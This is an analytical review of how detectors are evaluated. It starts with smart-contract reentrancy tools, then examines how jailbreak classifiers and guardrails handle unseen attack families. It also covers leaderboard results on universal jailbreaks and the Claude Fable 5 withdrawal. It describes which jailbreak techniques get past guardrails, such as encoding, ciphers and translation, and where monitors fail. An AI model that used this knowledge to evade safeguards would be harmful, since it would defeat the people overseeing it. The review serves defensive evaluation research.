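Liu and colleagues collected 73 real attacks in *Reentrancy Redux*, and these help explain why a rule based on the DAO attack would become less useful. Many of the attacks involved several contracts and projects, and some involved more than one blockchain. Liu's 2026 thesis on the same attacks, *The evolution and automated analysis of reentrancy attacks on EVM blockchains*, reports that cross-function attacks now make up 42.3% of incidents. (This must be a share of some number other than 73, because no whole number of attacks out of 73 gives 42.3%.) Cross-function reentrancy is one of the variants that Oyente missed in 2018. Attackers have also found ways other than the fallback function to gain control in the middle of a transaction.

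Some of the changes look like responses to detection. Liu found that attackers increasingly create their malicious contracts within the attack transaction itself, which leaves no gap between a contract's creation and its first use. BlockWatchdog's developers hoped to raise the alarm during that gap. In the attack on Revest Finance, the gap was about half an hour, and BlockWatchdog needed 64 seconds.

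A monitor that examines the transaction itself does not depend on the gap. *ReSect* (Liu, Xi and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes a newer monitor of this kind, which identified 95.6% of real reentrancy exploits, typically in 40 milliseconds. The thesis reports a false-positive rate of under one in 100,000. At that rate, the tool would raise fewer than 800 false alarms on Sereum's 78 million transactions, compared with roughly 46,700 from Sereum. But the developers built ReSect using what they had learned from the 73 attacks, so it may not detect new attack methods as well as it detects past exploits.

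### Tools, trained models and language models

All the detectors discussed so far follow rules that people wrote. Ressi and colleagues compared 12 such tools with 10 machine-learning models, which learn from labelled contracts, and 9 general-purpose language models, which received instructions but no examples. They used two collections: 432 contracts from earlier datasets, 120 of which have a reentrancy flaw, and 143 short scenarios they wrote themselves, about half of which are flawed. Each scenario isolates one reentrancy variant in under 30 lines of code, often alongside a safe version that looks much the same.

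They rank the systems mainly by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 lies between precision and recall, closer to the lower one, so a detector cannot get a high score by flagging everything or almost nothing. On the scenarios, Slither had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.82, which gives an F1 of 0.76.

According to the abstract, the best scores on the 432 contracts were 0.87 for tools and trained models and 0.96 for language models. On the scenarios, the best scores were 0.76 for tools and 0.82 for language models. The paper's full results include a higher score for tools on the contracts (0.92, by Slither) and a higher score for language models on the scenarios (0.85, by gpt-oss).

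| System | Kind | F1, contracts | F1, scenarios | Accuracy, contracts | Accuracy, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slither | Tool | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Oyente+ | Tool | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| CodeBERT | Trained model | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| XGBoost | Trained model | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| o3-mini | Language model | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | Language model | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
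| gpt-oss | Language model | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | Language model | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

The F1 scores in the table were not all calculated the same way. On the scenarios, GPT-4o's precision and recall were both 0.53, which should give an F1 of 0.53, but its reported F1 was 0.51. The scores for the commercial language models seem to be averages over flawed and safe contracts, while those for the tools cover only flawed contracts. Accuracy, the share of all labels that were correct, is safer for comparing systems. By that measure, o3-mini leads Slither by one percentage point on the 432 contracts, or about four contracts. On the scenarios, the best language models have a clear lead, which is 13 points for gpt-oss.

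F1 scores are harder to compare between the two collections, because F1 depends on how common flaws are. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.43 on the contracts and about 0.67 on the scenarios, so Slither's fall from 0.92 to 0.76 is worse than it looks. Slither still found most of the flaws in unfamiliar code, with recall falling only from 95% to 82%. But the share of safe contracts it wrongly flagged, calculated from the published figures, rose from about 5% to about a third. Oyente+, an updated version of Oyente, had the opposite problem of missing far more of the flaws, with recall falling from 75% to 32%.

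The trained models should have had an advantage on the scenarios. Ressi and colleagues trained them on all 432 contracts plus two-thirds of the scenarios, and tested them on the remaining third. Since the scenarios come in groups of close variants, the training data would often have included variants of a test scenario. Even so, the best trained model was right only 72% of the time. The models would probably have scored lower if whole groups had been kept out of the training data.

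Most of the language models did worse on the scenarios than on the contracts, which suggests that fixed patterns are not the whole problem. GPT-4o was right on 85% of the contracts but only 53% of the scenarios, little better than guessing. But gpt-oss barely declined. Its recall fell from 82% to 75%, and its false-positive rate stayed at 1–2%. Both models had the same instructions, so the absence of a hand-written rule can't explain the difference between them. The three language models that did best on the scenarios all reason step by step before answering, which may be the important difference, although nine models are too few to be sure.

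The language models were also told about the attack in their instructions, which defined reentrancy, described the usual protections and mentioned the cross-function and cross-contract forms. Some of the decline may come from inflated scores on the 432 contracts, most of which come from older public datasets that could have been in the models' training data. Ressi and colleagues also used several of the same models, including o3-mini, to find labels that needed rechecking, and they acknowledge that this may have helped o3-mini's score. But they ran the commercial models in April and May 2025, so newer models may well do better.

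### The same tools on different tests

Comparing one tool's results across several studies reveals the clearest pattern. The table shows the share of flawed or attacked contracts that each tool flagged.

| Tool | 120 flawed contracts (Ressi) | 13 reentrancy attacks (Chaliasos) | 159 targets (BlockWatchdog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oyente | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Mythril | 48% | 8% | under 1% |
| Securify, version 1 | 48% | not tested | 0% |
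| Sailfish | 42% | not tested | 11% |
| Slither | 95% | 85% | not tested |

Oyente, Mythril, Securify and Sailfish found between 42% and 75% of the known flaws in a research collection, but few or none in contracts that people had attacked. This strengthens the most important part of the 2023 finding, which had rested on eight cases. For every tool here except Slither, recall on the research collection was a poor guide to recall on real attacks.

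The studies give less support to Zheng and colleagues' explanation that the tools recognise only flaws involving `call.value()`. The tools' age is another possible cause, since Sailfish and Securify failed to process any of the 143 scenarios, which use recent versions of Solidity. But Mythril processed every scenario and flagged 66% of the flawed ones, including some that involved tokens, so age can't explain its results. Its trouble with real attacks may have more to do with program size, because it explores the possible paths through a program, and the number of paths grows very quickly in larger programs. The scenarios are under 30 lines long, while one attacking contract that BlockWatchdog found could interact with 105 others in a single chain of calls. Ressi and colleagues did not test the language models on the contracts from these attacks.

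The finding about false alarms also holds, even though precision was much higher in the 2026 comparison. Ressi and colleagues drew their safe contracts from ones that at least four of the five tools in the 2023 study had classified as safe, which removed many likely false alarms in advance. Flaws were also far more common in their collection than on Ethereum. Zheng and colleagues' tools analysed 123,215 contracts with 34 known flaws. If Slither kept its 95% recall and 5% false-positive rate on those contracts, it would find 32 of the flaws and raise about 6,200 false alarms, for a precision of roughly 0.5%.

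## How well do jailbreak classifiers catch attack families left out of their training?

A jailbreak classifier can catch most prompts from an attack family left out of its training, provided the family resembles ones it was trained on. In the most direct test, a small language model caught between 92% and 100% of the prompts in each of five held-out families. When another researcher held out whole datasets, recall ranged from nearly 100% to below 50%.

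### How a held-out family test works

Take a collection of labelled prompts with attack families F₁ to Fₖ. The tester removes every example of F₁, trains the classifier on what is left, and tests it on F₁ together with harmless prompts that were also absent from training. The tester then puts F₁ back, removes F₂, and continues until each family has had its turn. The cost of unfamiliarity for family *i* is

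drop*ᵢ* = recall on F*ᵢ* after training on other examples of F*ᵢ* − recall on F*ᵢ* after training on none.

Recall on a held-out family can mislead on its own, because some families are easy to detect even without training on them. The tester must also fix the threshold before looking at the held-out family, since an operator can't tune a threshold to an attack that nobody has seen.

The number of families limits what a test on left-out families can show, however many prompts each family has. Suppose the next family to appear is drawn at random from the same pool as the *n* families in the test. The chance that the classifier does worse on it than on any of them is then 1/(*n* + 1), ignoring ties. With five families that is one in six, and the test doesn't show how much worse the classifier would do. The real chance is probably higher, because attackers keep whatever works rather than choosing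 at random.

### Five families of jailbreak

Hawkins and colleagues started with 1,483 jailbreak prompts and 13,735 ordinary ones. For each of the five attack families with enough examples, they trained BERT with that family left out, then tested it on that family.

| Held-out family | Group | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character role play | Pretending | 96% | 0.99 |
| Superior model | Privilege escalation | 100% | 1.00 |
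| Sudo mode | Privilege escalation | 100% | 1.00 |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 96% | 0.99 |
| Ethical appeal | Ethical appeal | 92% | 0.99 |

Average recall was 98.3% on random splits, where every family was in the training data, and 96.8% across the five held-out families, so leaving a family out lowered recall by only 1.5 percentage points. BERT reached this recall without flagging everything. Its accuracy in the ethical appeal test was 99%, and if the test set kept the collection's ratio of about nine ordinary prompts to each jailbreak, the false-positive rate must have been below 1%.

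This is a good result, but the families were less new to the model than "held-out" implies. Three of the five belong to the privilege escalation group. When sudo mode was left out of training, the two families most similar to it were still included, and Hawkins and colleagues credit the near-perfect scores to this. Counting three groups is fairer than counting five families, and it raises the chance that the next one does worse than all those tested from one in six to one in four. Because families overlap, many prompts in the other held-out families probably used role play too.

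The family labels are another weakness. The researchers labelled a small part of the collection by hand and trained BERT classifiers to label the rest, with an accuracy above 80%. Both kinds of labelling error make the test easier. If the labeller overlooks an ethical appeal, that prompt stays in the training data and the family is no longer entirely new. If it wrongly labels a role-play prompt as an ethical appeal, the test set gains a prompt from a familiar family. For a rare family, 80% accuracy is also a very low bar. Ethical appeal accounted for 10 of at least 112 hand-labelled prompts, so a labeller that never used the label would have been right about 90% of the time. (Every count in the table of hand-labelled prompts is even, which suggests that it includes one reworded copy of each. In that case there were only five different ethical appeals.)

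Hawkins and colleagues do not report the size of each held-out set, which makes the 92% hard to interpret. If the set had 12 prompts, BERT missed one, and its true recall could be from 62% to nearly 100%. With 100 prompts, the range would be 85% to 96%. The paper concludes that the more distinct a jailbreak's strategy is, the less likely classifiers are to detect it. That is plausible, but the evidence for it in this experiment is a drop of about six points on one family.

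The prompts are also of an older kind, drawn from two public collections published in 2023 and 2024. Many of them address ChatGPT by name, and the most common keywords in the jailbreaks include "openai", "ethics", "morality" and "guidelines". Because many of the families discuss the developer and its rules, a classifier could recognise a held-out family from that shared content. An attack that never mentions the developer or its rules would be a harder test.

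### Attacks from a source the detector has not seen

Sorting prompts into families requires judgement, but it is usually clear which program or person produced a prompt. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) therefore held out attack sources, each defined as one attack method applied to one language model. Their eleven methods include programs that automatically search for effective prompts and a collection of prompts written by people.

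Their detector does a different job from a jailbreak classifier. Every prompt in the stream is an attack, and the detector raises an alarm when the attacks no longer seem to come from any known source. It works in four steps:

1. Use the target model's activations to measure how far the new prompt is from the centre of each known source.
2. Compare that distance with those of *nₖ* reference prompts from source *k*:

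   *pₖ* = (1 + number of reference prompts at least as far out) / (*nₖ* + 1).

A small *pₖ* means the prompt would be unusual for source *k*.
3. Average −log *pₖ* over the last ten prompts for each source, and keep the lowest average. This is the evidence against the best-fitting known source.
4. Raise an alarm if this lowest average is at least a threshold τ for three prompts in a row.

Each decision therefore depends on the last 12 prompts. Qian and colleagues also tested a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream. They ran both versions on 330 combinations of dataset, language model, held-out source and random seed (five seeds in all). They set the thresholds using known sources only. Each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched source halfway through.

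Neither version raised a false alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source. When a stream switched to an unseen source, the 12-prompt version detected the switch 45.8% of the time and the cumulative version 64.8%. Both figures are averages over sources with very different detection rates, and their 95% intervals are 34–63% and 49–79%. The new source supplied 500 prompts in a row, so a missed switch usually means that its prompts were too similar to a known source's for this method to tell them apart. That may not be a problem, because a classifier trained on the known source might also catch the new prompts, but Qian and colleagues did not test this.

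The method comes with a statistical guarantee about false alarms. If the last 12 prompts all come from one known source, the chance of an alarm at that point is at most

exp(−22(τ − μ)² / *b*²).

Here μ is the average of −log *p* for a source's own prompts, which is about 1, and *b* = log(*n* + 1) is the most evidence one prompt can contribute. With the study's threshold of 2.556 and, say, 100 reference prompts, the limit is about 8%. It applies to a single decision, so it guarantees almost nothing over a stream of 1,000 prompts. The absence of false alarms in 1,835 streams is much better evidence.

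The guarantee does not hold in several situations. For the first 11 prompts after a switch between two known sources, the window contains prompts from both, and the mixture may not match either source. When the stream switched between known sources every five prompts, 61% of streams set off a false alarm, compared with 2.7% when it switched every 40. The proof also assumes that prompts from one source are independent of one another, which would be false if an attacker adjusted each prompt based on the last response. The guarantee does not cover missed attacks. A separate result shows that detection becomes near-certain as the window grows, but only for sources far enough from every known one. If a new source produces the same pattern of *p*-values as a known source, no detector that relies on those values can distinguish them.

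Qian and colleagues tested whether the alarms would help in practice by replaying recorded attacks on one model. They held out each of ten sources in turn, again with five seeds, and sent every prompt that followed an alarm for stricter review. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 alone blocked 30.4% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding the alarms raised this to 37.4% or 40.0%, depending on the version of the alarms. A second guardrail improved from 39.7% to 47.1% or 49.7%.

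These gains are less impressive than they look, because sending any extra prompts for review can only increase the number of blocked attacks. Between 5.3% and 7.7% of the extra prompts were successful attacks, compared with 5.9% of all prompts in the streams (1,729 of 29,200), so choosing the extra prompts at random might have worked about as well. The replay also can't show whether the guardrails did worse on unseen sources, because the researchers do not report blocking rates for known and unseen sources separately.

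### Existing guardrails on ten attacks

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much jailbreaks reduce the share of harmful requests that guardrails flag. The study applied ten attacks to each of 1,879 harmful requests from four public collections, producing 18,790 prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 81.64% of the original requests but only 57.48% of the jailbreak versions. For OpenAI's moderation tool, the rate fell from 76.64% to 39.19%.

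The researchers did not control the guardrails' training data, so this is not strictly a held-out test. However, they cite Llama Guard's developers as saying that its training data contained no jailbreak attacks. If so, all ten methods were new to it, although the harms were familiar.

The average drop of 24 points comes mostly from three of the ten attacks, which disguise the text itself. Llama Guard missed most of those prompts. Its average on the other seven attacks, calculated from the published figures, is about 76%, only five or six points below its score on the plain requests.

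| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard text encoding | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Simple cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Translation into a less common language | 32.7% | 76.3% |
| Other seven attacks, average | about 76% | about 97% |

The two guardrails in the table differ in their prior exposure to the attacks. DecipherGuard is Yang and colleagues' own system, a version of Llama Guard with extra training and a first stage that turns disguised text back into English. Its overall recall of 94.05% is not evidence about new attack families, because all ten attacks were in its training data. The researchers randomly split the prompts for each attack, using 5% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for the final test. The first stage also handles exactly the three disguises used in the test.

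The training and test prompts also shared some harmful requests, because every attack uses the same 1,879. If the researchers split each attack's prompts independently, about 37% of the test prompts contained a request that appeared in training under another attack (1 − 0.95⁹).

The false-alarm test was easy too. The published scores imply that DecipherGuard flagged about 1% of 2,000 harmless instructions, but none of those instructions had been encoded, translated or put into a jailbreak template. The extra training consisted entirely of attacks labeled "unsafe", so the model could have learned to flag anything in an odd format and still done equally well on this test. Yang and colleagues could have checked for this by encoding some harmless requests.

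### New goals and new methods

A test can hold out certain attack goals instead of certain ways of asking. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) separated a prompt's goal, such as cheating in an exam, from its framing, such as a film script in which a character explains how. They had a language model rewrite known prompts, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other the same. They then trained a small network on pairs of these prompts to extract two sets of numbers from a model's activations, one for the goal and one for the framing.

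Their detector, FrameShield, uses only a prompt's framing. It learns typical framings from about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose framing differs from them by more than a threshold. The threshold is meant to flag about 5% of harmless prompts. The version that also selects the most informative layer of the model was 74% to 94% accurate on eight language models, while an earlier detector of the same general type was 59% to 75% accurate.

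Farzam and colleagues present generalisation to unseen goals as a strength of the design, and their test on unfamiliar prompts uses goals left out of training. A detector that ignores the goal should pass this test, because the part of the prompt it examines hasn't changed. The table shows how this differs from a test that leaves out whole attack families.

| | Familiar method | New method |
|---|---|---|
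| Familiar goal | Random split | Held-out family test |
| New goal | Farzam and colleagues' test | Both are new |

FrameShield's results therefore concern the third degree of novelty, a new kind of harm, and provide little evidence about the second, a new family. The framings were not very varied, because the original jailbreaks all came from one earlier paper on an automated attack and the researchers asked for new framings similar to those. A held-out family test would need framings from a different method. A detector that looks only for unusual framing might do well on such a test, because it defines what is normal from harmless prompts and doesn't need a list of attacks. But it could also flag a harmless request with an unusual framing or miss a harmful request without one.

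Llama Guard has roughly the opposite design. Its developers trained it to recognise categories of harm, so we could reasonably expect it to handle new framings better than new goals. It did fairly well on seven of Yang and colleagues' ten attacks, where the request was still in readable English or close to it.

### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin reported an overall drop in AUC on held-out datasets, as well as results for individual datasets. Six of these datasets had official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy when training included other prompts from the same dataset with accuracy when it included none.

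| Dataset | Familiar source | Held out | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

(The two accuracy figures for a dataset come from different samples of it, so small differences mean little.)

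Four of the six drops are over 16 points, much larger than the 1.5-point average drop in Hawkins and colleagues' test. The enron dataset contains only harmless emails, so accuracy on it is the share of emails that the classifier let through. The classifier's false-positive rate on these emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when its training data included none from that source. Unfamiliar text causes errors whether it is harmless or an attack, and a test that holds out only attacks will miss the errors on harmless text.

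The choice of dataset affected detection more than the kind of attack did. When each dataset was left out of training in turn, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. Both contain plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak added. By the usual definition that makes them the same kind of attack, so training on one should help the classifier detect the other.

Results also depended on which language model supplied the activations. On a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, recall was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B. Both had an AUC above 0.99 on random splits, so that score did not predict the failure.

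Some results on separate datasets are much better. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that a guardrail trained on the WildGuardMix dataset caught 96.15% of the jailbreaks in another dataset, WildJailbreak. Fomin's classifier was only 78.6% accurate on WildJailbreak when that dataset was held out. The two detectors differ in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which is better, but it does show that a dataset's difficulty depends on the detector. As with Fomin's held-out datasets, some of the strategies in WildJailbreak may also have been in WildGuardMix.

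### Why the results disagree

Detection probably depends most on how far the held-out attacks are from the training data. Qian and colleagues measured this distance as the average evidence against the nearest known source minus the threshold. Across the eleven attack methods, it had a correlation of 0.98 with the share of switches detected. A high correlation is expected, because the alarm depends on whether the same evidence exceeds the same threshold. Still, the result shows that resemblance to a single known source is enough for their detector to miss a new one, even if the attack looks nothing like the others.

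An ordinary classifier should detect a new attack family more easily if that family resembles the ones it was trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes what may be the most favourable held-out family test so far. Its detector, AdvGuard, caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from four held-out families, with no false positives in test sets of about 2,000 examples. All four families are attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. Attacks with one narrow aim are likely to have a lot in common even when their methods differ, whereas jailbreaks can be about anything.

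Detection rates can differ greatly between attack families even when none was deliberately left out of training. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a test of one guard model against two kinds of automated attack, with 300 attempts each. The first kind got past the guard 9 times (3%) and the second 58 times (about 19%), although the second typically tried only 24 candidate prompts per attempt, compared with 720 for the first. Testing only the first kind would have greatly underestimated the guard's failure rate against the second.

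Classifiers score higher when their training and test prompts share a source. Nearly all of Hawkins and colleagues' jailbreaks came from one collection, so a held-out family still resembled the training prompts in style and vocabulary. Fomin's held-out datasets did not have this overlap. Sometimes the training data includes the test prompts themselves. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its guardrail was trained on parts of two test sets. On one of them, recall was 99.6% for the leaked attack category and 78.4% for everything else. The leaked category may also have been easier, so the leak may not explain the whole difference. On the other, recall was 99.9%, which the paper warns readers not to treat as an independent estimate.

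Label quality matters differently in each design. Hawkins and colleagues mislabeled some attack families, which probably made their test easier. Qian and colleagues knew the source of every prompt, but two programs with different names may use much the same strategy, so a correct label doesn't ensure that the attack is new. Fomin's dataset labels are also correct, but datasets differ in more than their attacks, and those other differences may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

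The choice of threshold can change the measured detection rate as much as any of these factors. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's classifier caught 71.2% of jailbreaks from held-out datasets, with a false-positive rate of 6.8%. At 0.9, it caught 59.5%, with a false-positive rate of 3.7%. Results are also hard to compare if researchers set the threshold on one kind of text and use it on another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which covers four detectors and twelve jailbreak families, reports that thresholds set on tidy collections of harmless prompts often produced too many false alarms on real users' messages. Correcting the thresholds showed that detectors had low recall on some families despite a high AUC.

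A lower threshold helps only if the missed attacks scored just below the old one. That may have been true of ethical appeal in Hawkins and colleagues' test, where AUC stayed at 0.99 while recall fell to 92%. It was not true of the three detectors Biswas (2026) tested in *Confidently Wrong* on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model has to process. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in one dataset and kept it fixed for other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, and in every case they gave the missed attacks an average score of 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch those would probably flag a large share of harmless text as well.

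Developers can instead add examples of the missed family, but this can make detection of other families worse. Some of the detectors in *Beyond AUROC* compare each prompt with a reference set of examples. Changing that set to improve detection of one family sometimes reduced detection of others. A developer who retests only the added family would not notice the decline.

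## What do classifiers in use miss?

Most published failures of the safeguards on deployed AI models do not clearly involve a novel attack. In some cases, the attack was already public and the developer had no effective defence against it. In others, the harm was outside the classifier's stated scope, or the classifier was not running.

These causes are harder to tell apart in a product than in an experiment. Researchers who hold out an attack family know what the training data contained, but outsiders who test a commercial model usually don't. These outside testers also test the whole system, including the main model's own refusals. A successful attack has got past every layer, but the testers can't tell which layer stopped a failed one.

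### Known attacks that still worked

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI compared the flagship models of four companies in July 2026. The researchers combined 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, public code and online forums, into 1,500 attacks. A program picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500.

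The researchers tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half of the requests ask for specific technical information without giving a purpose, and the other half are openly harmful. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the test had three stages, with separate results for each model and domain:

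1. Try every attack on 8 requests from the domain, and keep those that succeed on at least 4.
2. Try the remaining attacks on 24 different requests, and keep those that succeed on at least half.
3. Try what is left on all 72 requests. An attack that succeeds on at least 75% of them counts as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one |
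|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs assume random search by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating the actual price of an attack. For the two models that withstood the attacks, the cost given is a statistical lower limit.

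Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 failed against known kinds of attack. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that every weakness found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have patched widely shared prompts, so they rewrote the techniques, and most of the exact prompts were new. The attacks were therefore new only in the first degree, in their wording and combination. Even so, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

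The expert mostly found more ways to exploit the same weak points as the random attacks. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. A new version of a model did not reliably remove the weak points. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in every other domain found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

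For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, no successes in 1,000 random attempts means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of all valid combinations are universal jailbreaks, by the formula used earlier for the eight smart-contract attacks. But the 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so up to 300,000 or so could still work. The expert's 500 failures are more reassuring, because the expert's attacks succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5. Testing also found no universal jailbreaks for the same companies' previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

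The automatic grader probably made all the counts too low. People checked 600 responses and found that it had missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If its errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count. The absence of biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 is therefore weak evidence of safety. The undercount matters less for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which also had no jailbreaks in the cyber domain, where the grader missed only 11.4%.

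Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses. Such attacks take more resources but can work better against strong defences. The two models resisted fixed attacks built mostly from public techniques, which is little evidence of how they would do against a new family of attacks. Timm and colleagues credit the result to more than a year of work on layered defences, including classifiers. That is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because it covered only the final answers.

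In May 2026, FAR.AI found that a jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared on social media also worked on the next version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The newer model refused every harmful request made directly, but the jailbreak worked on 100% of the requests without any changes, and two other attacks worked on 99.6%.

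The jailbreak was already online, where the developer could have found it and tested for it, so novelty does not explain this failure. Struppek and colleagues were testing the safeguards built into the model, so it also wasn't strictly a classifier failure. A separate classifier trained on the public jailbreak would probably have caught it on DeepSeek's own service, but would not have protected the copies that people run themselves, which the developer cannot patch after release.

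### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The best candidate for a new kind of attack is the one that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. The company released the model on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. A small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

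The cybersecurity classifiers had done well in tests before the launch. Anthropic says a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing.

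On June 12, the US government applied export controls to both models after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* also attributes the restrictions to a cybersecurity jailbreak. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

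Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor. In its own tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It counts the behaviour among the low-risk requests that fall within its safety margin. The government evidently took the report more seriously, at least at first.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

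The old classifier missed an attack that Anthropic intended it to block, but it is unclear whether the attack was new. Neither the technique nor the classifier's training data is public, so the attack could have come from a new family or been a new version of a familiar one. The earlier test with 30 public techniques does not resolve this, because it covered planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, while the Amazon report was mostly about finding vulnerabilities.

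By then Anthropic had trained the classifier to recognise the technique, so the 99% figure describes performance on a known attack. Anthropic published no results for other attack families alongside that figure.

### What Anthropic designed the classifiers to block

In July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. Much of it concerns dual-use requests, which could help either an attacker or a defender.

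| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't find | Block until there are better controls on who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
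| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs | Allow |
| Out of scope | Fraud without a hacking element, cheating in games, web scraping, stealing from cryptocurrency wallets | Leave to other classifiers or allow |

The list helps readers tell a missed attack from a deliberate omission. Someone who gets help with a scam that involves no hacking has not evaded the cybersecurity classifiers, even if the scam does more damage than some of the hacking they block. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks that only make the model reveal its system prompt, because it already publishes those prompts.

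Some of the boundaries depend on facts that are not in the request. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A request to test a company's network could have the same wording in both cases. The category of a request to find a vulnerability depends on what other widely available models can do. As those models improve, the same request could be high-risk in June and low-risk by December, and a classifier trained on the June labels would then misclassify it.

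The intended scope of the classifiers has changed even more in biology. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its added protections were "narrowly focused" on certain tasks in the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They therefore did less to block routes to a weapon that did not involve those tasks. By the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of bioweapons requests was enough, and it had the classifier block almost all biology requests.

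This broad scope reduced the need to anticipate particular weapons, but it also blocked students and doctors. Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August 2026. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The classifier still covers virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would generally still flag harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no recall figure.

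### Misuse outside the classifiers' scope

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names, countries and institutions.

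| Research | What the safeguards did | Apparent cause of any miss |
|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya virus | Blocked help with a grant application; Claude later helped edit research outputs | Unclear |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Weaker safeguards on older or smaller models |
| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Allowed Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application | Outside the scope |
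| Atlas of venom toxins | Allowed most of the work | Outside the scope |
| Redesign of several toxins | Allowed most of the work | Outside the scope |

The two toxin projects continued largely without interference "by design". Anthropic built the classifier to keep novices from obtaining information about known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. These researchers were experts working on new compounds, which could become medicines or poisons. This is the third degree of novelty described earlier, a new kind of harm. Better recall on the existing categories would not have changed the result, because the classifier was working as intended.

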